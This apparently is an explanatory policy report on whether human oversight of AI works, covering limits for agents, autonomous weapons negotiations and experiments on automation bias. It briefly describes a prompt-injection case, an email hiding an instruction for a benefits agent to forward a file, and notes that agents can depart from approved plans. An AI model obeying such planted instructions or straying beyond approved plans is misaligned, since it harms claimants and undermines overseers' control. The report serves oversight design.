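Suppose the salaries come to 400,000 dollars and the margin is 5 per cent, so the ceiling is 420,000. If the agent adds a zero to a salary of 4,000, the total rises to 436,000 and the transfer fails. If it pays that salary twice, the total is 404,000 and the transfer goes through. The cap only limits the size of a loss, so the company still needs someone to check for smaller errors. A cap on single payments also needs a daily limit, because an agent that may spend up to 500 dollars at a time can spend 50,000 in 100 payments.

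The Spanish guidance sets a "Rule of 2" that a system should never process uncontrolled input, access sensitive information and act autonomously all at once, according to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. The benefits agent would break this rule if it read claimants' emails, opened their medical records and sent messages without approval. Someone could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to forward a file. The office could fix this by having a caseworker approve outgoing messages, or by giving the emails to a separate agent that can't open medical records.

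### Who can halt the agent

An agent that takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes about four a minute, so a person watching the log would fall behind almost immediately. The power to halt an agent is useful only if something alerts the person who has it. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to use a tool.

Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI system checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must return to a person for input. If it is running where no person can respond, the process ends, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

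IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when it can't reach the human supervisor. But the benefits office should decide separately for each action what happens when nobody answers. If the system blocks the agent from stopping a payment at midnight, the family still gets its money, but if it blocks the agent from releasing one, the family waits until morning.

Any caseworker could be allowed to pause the agent on one claim, and a duty manager to stop it entirely. The manager also needs a list of agents to stop, because an agent can start others to do parts of its work. IMDA recommends a central register in which each agent has its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The manager can then withdraw permissions from the agent and all the agents it started.

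### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier account, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so how often people turn approval requests off is a clearer sign that they aren't checking than how often they approve them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent stopped a planted dangerous command, and the rate was lower among those who had already answered many requests.

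*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each step to watching for problems, which may be a reasonable use of their time if they can recognise those problems.

The figures on plans suggest that they are a better point at which to ask for approval, because a plan has enough detail to disagree with and comes before the work starts. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a danger. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so its permissions have to limit it to roughly what the person agreed to.

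Anthropic used its findings to justify making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. The checking system blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the gap is large enough that a drafter should not assume a human click is safer than an automated check. However, an automated check doesn't meet a legal requirement that a person approve the action, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

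### How much the riskiest 2 per cent must contain

If each check takes three minutes, checking all 2,000 of the benefits agent's daily actions takes 100 hours. The office would need 15 caseworkers on seven-hour shifts to supervise one agent. Checking only the riskiest 2 per cent, or 40 actions, would take two hours a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the harmful actions are among the 40. Suppose ten actions a day would harm someone, and the office will tolerate one getting through. If caseworkers stop every harmful action they see, the 40 must include at least nine of the ten, or 90 per cent. A random 2 per cent of actions would include, on average, only 2 per cent of the harmful ones, so the selection method has to find 45 times as many harmful actions as random selection would.

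Caseworkers will miss some, which raises the share:

required share = (harmful actions − tolerated actions) ÷ (harmful actions × proportion that reviewers stop)

If reviewers stop 95 per cent of the harmful actions they see, the 40 actions selected for review must include about 95 per cent of all the harmful ones, and if reviewers stop 90 per cent, the 40 must include every one. Below 90 per cent, no selection is good enough. At the 13.6 per cent rate in Anthropic's test, more than eight of the ten harmful actions would get through even if the office picked the right 40 every day.

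Anthropic's earlier tests give an idea of how well software can make the selection. A cautious filter missed 6.6 per cent of risky actions but wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but the misses rose to 17 per cent. The risky set contained only 52 actions, all from coding, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. Applied to the benefits agent, they would work out as follows:

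| Filter | Actions to check each day | Time needed | Share of harmful actions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | About 178 | About 9 hours | 93% |
| Two-stage | About 16 | About 50 minutes | 83% |

The two-stage filter takes well under two hours but falls short of the 90 per cent that the office needs. The cautious filter reaches 90 per cent only if reviewers stop nearly everything, and it takes more than four times the planned time.

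Narrower permissions would help more. If they prevented six of the ten harmful actions, four would remain. The office could then keep to its limit of letting one through a day if reviewers checked 83 per cent of the remaining harmful actions and stopped 90 per cent of those they checked. The two-stage filter would be just about enough if it still caught the same share of these harder cases.

The office should set different limits for different kinds of harm. It might tolerate one misdirected reminder a day but no deleted files. Under the formula, a limit of zero can be met only with perfect selection and perfect reviewers, so the agent should not be able to delete files.

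To find out how many harmful actions fall outside the 2 per cent, the office has to check some of the other 1,960 actions at random. Checking 20 a day would take an hour and give a sample of 1,000 after 50 working days. Two harmful actions in that sample would suggest that about four a day go unreviewed. Even if the sample contained none, the true figure could plausibly be as high as six a day. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one, the office would need a sample of about 5,900 actions with no harmful ones, which would take more than a year at 20 a day.

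## Keeping human judgement over the use of force

An army with autonomous weapons, like an office with AI agents, can have a person approve each action or set limits beforehand and let the system act within them. Governments have argued about this choice at the UN for more than ten years. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

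### What campaigners wanted from "meaningful"

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It reasoned that most people would not accept a machine using force with no human control, and it chose the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where an operator merely presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to. The group later explained that such control requires predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and a person who is accountable for the result.

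The phrase was vague enough for many governments to support, but they disagreed as soon as they tried to put it into a legal text. The United States prefers "judgment", which a commander can exercise while planning an attack, hours before a weapon fires. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its "specific forms and methods", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye told the expert group that the words should not imply constant direct control or create a new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript.

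These disputes over wording are also about which weapons to allow, because a precise definition could make some existing or planned weapons unlawful. States that want those weapons can block a decision in a forum that works by consensus.

The drafts grew weaker. A November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the wording was that such control is "needed" and that states "should" ensure it, but the prohibitions no longer included weapons that lacked it.

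### The Pentagon's directive and the political declaration

When the US Defense Department revised its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the revised directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but no type of weapon is banned and an operator does not have to approve each strike. Some defensive systems are exempt from the review, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles while an operator watches, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

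The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that in The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, had asked the Pentagon what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

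In 2023 the United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. It covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. Endorsing governments promise to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, to have senior officials oversee the systems with the most serious consequences, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and it leaves open whether anyone must look at a target before an attack.

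### What the UN negotiators wrote and deleted

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group worked from a draft that the chair revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission and that people can deactivate it in time.

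The definition determines which weapons any future rule would cover. In September 2026 the chair recorded that a weapon's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. On his reading, a drone that an officer sends against six particular tanks may fall outside the definition, while one that looks for any tank in the valley falls inside it.

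The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. IANS, relaying the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, reports that the two delegations removed:

- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack;
- wording that required the weapons to be predictable and reliable;
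- references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out why a weapon attacked and who was responsible.

The report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law. But only days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that predictability and reliability were essential to making that control meaningful. Russia answers that existing law already applies in full to these weapons, so extra restrictions are unnecessary. Existing law prohibits attacks whose effects a commander cannot limit as the law requires, but it doesn't specify how much testing a commander needs before relying on a weapon, a detail the deleted wording could have led to.

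Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

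The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that serious states will have to look elsewhere. His account is more persuasive than Switzerland's because the group already had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, and the new mandate still lets any state block binding rules.

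The consensus rule lets a few states block negotiations that most support. In the General Assembly's First Committee in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that called for completing the expert group's text with a view to future negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia, and eight abstained. The United States had voted for a resolution on the subject a year earlier. Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, but a majority could use the Assembly to start treaty talks that no single state can veto.

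Campaigners did something similar with anti-personnel mines, and governments negotiating outside the weapons convention agreed a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the countries least likely to build them, though it could still make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

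Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons, at least in brief statements. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

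The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 promise. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, the launch would be consistent with the 2024 statement because a person made the decision. The 2022 promise would also require people to be involved in producing the warning, for instance by comparing it with a separate radar. Neither statement is a treaty, and neither includes any means of checking compliance. An early version of the political declaration repeated the 2022 promise, but the final version left it out.

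| Text | What triggers the duty? | Who is the human? | What may they do? | When do they act? | What proves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** (2023): binds the Pentagon | Developing or using an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Commanders, operators, senior reviewers | Exercise "appropriate" judgement; approve or refuse a new weapon | Before development, before fielding, in use | Reviews and test results |
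| **Political declaration** (2023): voluntary | Developing or using military AI | "Relevant personnel" and senior officials | Oversee; switch off | Throughout the system's life | Documentation that defence staff can audit |
| **UN draft** (December 2025): superseded | Developing or using an autonomous weapon | People in a responsible chain of command | Limit targets, area and time; deactivate | Mostly before the attack | Legal reviews, tests, investigations of incidents |
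| **Biden–Xi statement** (2024): voluntary | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Not specified | Decide | Before launch | Nothing |

### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

A person can control a weapon at several levels. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy mobile radars in a valley:

| Level | What a person decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The drone recognises radars, and an operator can call it off | It meets a vehicle that its testers never tried |
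| Target type | It may attack only military radars | A civilian weather radar looks similar |
| Area and duration | It may search one valley for two hours and attack at most three times | Civilians enter the valley after launch |
| Single strike | An operator looks at the image and approves the attack | The operator trusts a wrong label, or loses contact with the drone |

People who want a human to approve each attack argue that the law of war requires judgements about particular circumstances, which change. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. A commander who listed the bus as a target in the morning cannot know who is on it in the afternoon, but an operator watching it might.

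Requiring human approval for each use of force fails when there is no time to give it. A missile that travels at 900 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away will hit in 30 seconds. If several arrive together, a sailor who has to approve each interception may lose the ship. A drone that must wait for permission also needs a working radio link, so it becomes useless when an enemy jams the signal. This is one of the main military arguments for autonomy.

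Approval can also become a formality. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of Anthropic's chatbot, according to a Washington Post report cited by IANS. An army would need 63 analysts, each working one eight-hour shift, to spend half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets, but only five to spend two minutes on each. A rule that a person must approve every strike allows both, though automation bias is likely to be worse with two-minute checks.

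The opposing view is that a commander who sets the targets, area and duration has already exercised judgement. How well those limits work depends on what the weapon encounters. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a missile launcher. If it watches a road for an hour at night and two lorries pass, the chance of a mistake is about 4 per cent. Over six hours on a market day, with 100 lorries an hour, it will make about 12 mistakes. A cap of two attacks would limit the damage, but both might hit civilians.

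Limits set beforehand are therefore enough only if the commander can predict both how the weapon will behave and who will be in the area. That is a reasonable assumption for a ship intercepting missiles in open sea but a poor one for a drone over a town. This need for prediction also makes the September deletions hard to defend. Two states that reject approval of each strike removed references to predictability and reliability, even though states with that position depend on those qualities the most.

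The ICRC proposes strict limits on autonomous weapons instead of requiring human approval for every attack. It would ban those that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out attacks on a bus, but a tank's crew can surrender too. A country facing a large infantry attack would also be reluctant to give up weapons that could stop it.

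A drafter could combine the two positions by requiring an operator to approve each strike unless the weapon is intercepting incoming munitions or the commander has recorded why no civilians will be in the area. The rule should also bar a weapon that loses contact from starting a new attack. This protects civilians at some military disadvantage, and a government that won't accept that disadvantage should have to defend a different default.

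### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a contract dispute raised the question of who may set these limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not reject them in principle. He offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve the models' reliability.

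The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already governed its conduct, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. When Anthropic refused to change its position, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026).

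The two sides disagreed more about autonomous weapons than the word "lawful" might suggest. Directive 3000.09 permits a fully autonomous weapon that passes review, so Anthropic's contract term was stricter than American policy.

The Pentagon is right that voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and that a firm could change its terms during a war. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and the Pentagon can change or waive its own directive without a vote in Congress. Congress could settle this by writing a reliability test into law. Even then, Anthropic's exception would not cover the chatbot in the Iran war if people chose the final targets, however little time they had.

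### What civilian rules leave out

Hardly any of the civilian rules on human control apply to the military use of force. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exclusion, the Council of Europe's treaty does not cover national defence, and the US memorandum on high-impact AI exempts national security systems. National strategies do little to fill the gap, since only 15 of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin read make national security a goal.

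Governments defend these exclusions by arguing that armed forces have their own law and need secrecy. A company can't publish the weaknesses of a targeting system as it might those of a hiring tool. But secrecy doesn't justify leaving out the duties themselves, because a defence ministry could require trained overseers, a minimum review time per target and tests with planted errors, and let an inspector with security clearance check the results.

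The exclusions also depend on systems staying in military use. The ICRC warns that police could end up using autonomous weapons built for war. If a European police force took over a military system that identifies people in a crowd, the AI Act could apply to the new use, including its rule that two people confirm each match. The system might have been designed without a screen for either person to check the match.

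## Testing whether human oversight works

Human control requirements assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes, but the officials who write them rarely cite evidence that people can. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, gave the first full account of this problem in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). The paper reports, among other evidence, that police officers in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

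### What 41 policies assumed

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. But even officials with real discretion often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that demand meaningful involvement expect reviewers to understand the system and not depend on it. But in some experiments, explanations made people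 trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

Green also argues that a promise of human oversight can make a poor system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it can change sentences, and a score that changes sentences has to be accurate, which a judge's discretion can't ensure.

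Green instead proposes that agencies produce evidence before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed a public, democratic review.

A caseworker who is less accurate than an algorithm overall may still have information it lacks, such as the contents of a payslip. Whether oversight helps depends on how well people recognise such cases. Green does not account for this when reasoning that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, so it is unrealistic to expect the same people to check them. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and calls the size of the improvement an open empirical question.

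### Experiments with recruiters, lenders and doctors

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues worked on it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they had chosen had performed.

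About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, but those who used the discriminatory system favoured men, and the system also biased their choices against Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The warning evidently did not protect applicants, which suggests that an on-screen message may not be enough for providers to meet the AI Act's duty on automation bias.

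Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply approving its recommendations. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. They rejected many useful recommendations and were still influenced by its bias. An inspector therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with a machine as proof of good oversight.

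The setting was artificial because the professionals had six facts about each applicant and could not phone a referee. How much people defer to machines also varies widely between experiments. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased system selected the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without the system chose equally across groups.

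*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

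Designers often add sources so that people can check a system's answer, but here a source that seemed to support a wrong answer made doctors less likely to reject it. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The difference is large, although the exact rates are uncertain because the groups are small.

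Other kinds of explanation have had similar problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Practice may not help much either. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

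Reviewers may also not realize that they are missing defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Asking reviewers whether they are doing a good job is therefore a nearly useless test of oversight.

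### Where reviewers improved the result

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, people did better than the machine. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of working, it calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's, with 1 meaning equal chances.

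| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |

Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they picked from it and 0.88 for those they then found by searching. Much of the improvement thus came from being able to search beyond the list. The professionals in the European experiment could only choose between two applicants, and they saw each applicant's gender and nationality, whereas Jobindex hides names, photos and gender.

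Results were also fairer when recruiters paid closer attention to candidates. The ratio was 0.73 for candidates whose summaries the recruiters saw, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted.

This is good evidence that oversight can reduce bias, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of job. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The ratio does not measure whether the candidates were suitable, and the company does not know who got the jobs.

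Human oversight has had some success in public services too. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

A trial with pathologists produced the most reassuring figures. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy improved more often than it fell after AI assistance. It fell in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and in 0.2 per cent the pathologist had adopted the system's error.

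Such figures can mislead because they are shares of all observations, including the many in which the machine was right and nobody could have adopted an error. By the same measure, doctors in the dermatology study gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one in 2.3 per cent of decisions (17 of 736). But they had only 48 chances to make that mistake, so they made it 35 per cent of the time. Readers therefore can't judge a claim that automation bias is rare without knowing how often the machine was wrong.

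### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker may follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office mainly risk the first kind, because they see only the claims the system flagged.

Time pressure makes both worse. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why fairness varied from month to month. People may also hand the checking back to a machine. McClune cites a report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

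People lose skills they stop using. A loan officer who has not assessed an application from scratch for three years will find it harder to spot a wrong score, and automation tends to leave people with the hardest cases. Experience does not guarantee good oversight either. Kaya and Bogers describe a recruitment experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI system, apparently because they put in less effort.

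Many reviewers lack the information they need to improve. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they had no feedback on whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well. They also wanted guidance on when to override the system. The caseworkers in the benefits office may lack feedback too, because if a family never appeals, the caseworker who wrongly confirmed the stopped payment never learns of the mistake.

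Some reviewers can see the mistake but have no real power to refuse. The professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they represented their employer's view even when it conflicted with their own idea of fairness. McClune argues that AI systems penalise the person whom the AI Act expects to override them. This can happen even if no one forbids overrides. If accepting a score takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a caseworker with 150 files to clear will reject very few.

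These causes need different remedies, and more training addresses only some of them. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends moving from individual checks to a wider system of oversight, including clear rules on overriding, continuous monitoring of results, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

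### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs blame in a way that protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

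Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but places more responsibility on the chief and the companies for choosing to put such a system into use.

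A human control requirement can create a crumple zone by accident. The benefits office's log records which caseworker approved each stopped payment, but not which manager decided that four caseworkers could handle 600 claims a day. When a newspaper reports that a family lost its home, the person identified in the log is a caseworker who had 2.8 minutes to read the file. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring the log to show the reviewer's workload that day and who set it.

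Measuring how well reviewers perform would also help. If an office knows that its caseworkers catch three errors in ten, it cannot credibly blame a missed error on one person's negligence. Managers may prefer not to know for this reason, so a law that relies on human review should require the measurement.

### Holding the firm responsible

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had similar doubts about relying on individual reviewers. The executives suggested that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability for what their systems do.

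AI agents are one reason for the doubts about human oversight. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Firms had made a similar point at three roundtables in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system as a whole produces (Bank of England, 2026). The participants have a financial interest in this view, because they would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

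The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) still lists human approval of every decision as an option where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For agents, it also describes broader control, in which people decide how much autonomy a system has. The practices, which are voluntary, say firms should reward staff for the quality of their reviews and assess whether overseers are effective. Firms should also investigate when people approve everything an agent recommends, or override it so often that something must be wrong with it. Firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

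Holding a firm accountable has a clear advantage over blaming a clerk because it puts pressure on the people who control budgets and staffing. But a bank usually answers for a bad system after the harm, and a customer who has been refused a loan still needs someone who can reopen the file. A bank could also decide that an occasional penalty is cheaper than careful review.

The FSB suggests that if a supplier will not disclose enough about its system, a firm can compensate with controls such as more intense human oversight. This fits poorly with the evidence, because the reviewers would be checking a system whose weaknesses they knew very little about. The FSB itself calls such controls sub-optimal, and extra testing before launch, which it also suggests, is the better choice.

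### How to run a test with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them some. The benefits office could do it like this:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Closed claims that a tribunal or a careful audit has settled are best. If the office uses its caseworkers' old decisions as the answers, reviewers will score well for repeating old mistakes.
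2. **Plant wrong outputs in the normal queue.** They should resemble mistakes the system really makes, including some that only show up when someone opens a second document. Reviewers should know that the office runs tests but not which files belong to one. The files should use invented names, and the software must stop any letter or payment from going out.
3. **Keep planted errors rare.** If one file in five is wrong, reviewers will soon expect mistakes and look harder than they normally do.
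4. **Count wrongful overturning as well as catches.** A caseworker who rejected every output would catch every error. To count the damage, an independent panel should decide the overturned cases again without knowing what the system or the caseworker concluded.
5. **Compare three arrangements.** These are the system alone, caseworkers who can't see its output, and the two together.
6. **Test under normal conditions.** That means the usual staff and time per file, including on the busiest day of the month.

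Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If the office plants 50 errors and caseworkers catch 15, the measured rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 44 per cent. With 200 planted errors and 60 catches, the range narrows to between 24 and 37 per cent.

If the test result is poor, the office should look for the cause by changing one condition at a time and testing again. If caseworkers catch twice as many errors when they have ten minutes per file, they were short of time. If they catch more when they record their own view before seeing the score, the cause was probably automation bias. If they spot the errors but don't overturn them, the office should look at what happens to people who do.

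Planted errors measure only how well people catch the mistakes that the testers thought of, however large the sample. The independent panel should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary cases that reviewers approved, which may turn up kinds of error that nobody planted.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the benefits office's system stops 10,000 payments and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Without review, 500 families wrongly lose their money. Caseworkers then check all 10,000 cases, which takes about 467 hours at 2.8 minutes per case. They catch 30 per cent of the errors, so they correct 150 and miss 350. But they also overturn 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, releasing 190 payments that should have stayed stopped. The total number of errors rises from 500 to 540.

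The general rule follows from the same steps. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. For each case, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if it removes more than it adds:

*f* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

Here that is 0.30 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.6 per cent. If caseworkers overturn more than that share of correct decisions, they make the result worse instead of better.

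The break-even rate depends heavily on how good the machine is. With reviewers who always catch 30 per cent of the errors, it changes as follows:

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | Break-even rate of wrongful overturning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 150 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30 | 0.3% |

When an office buys a better system, a review process that used to help may therefore start to do harm, even though the caseworkers work exactly as before. The office should repeat the test after every major update.

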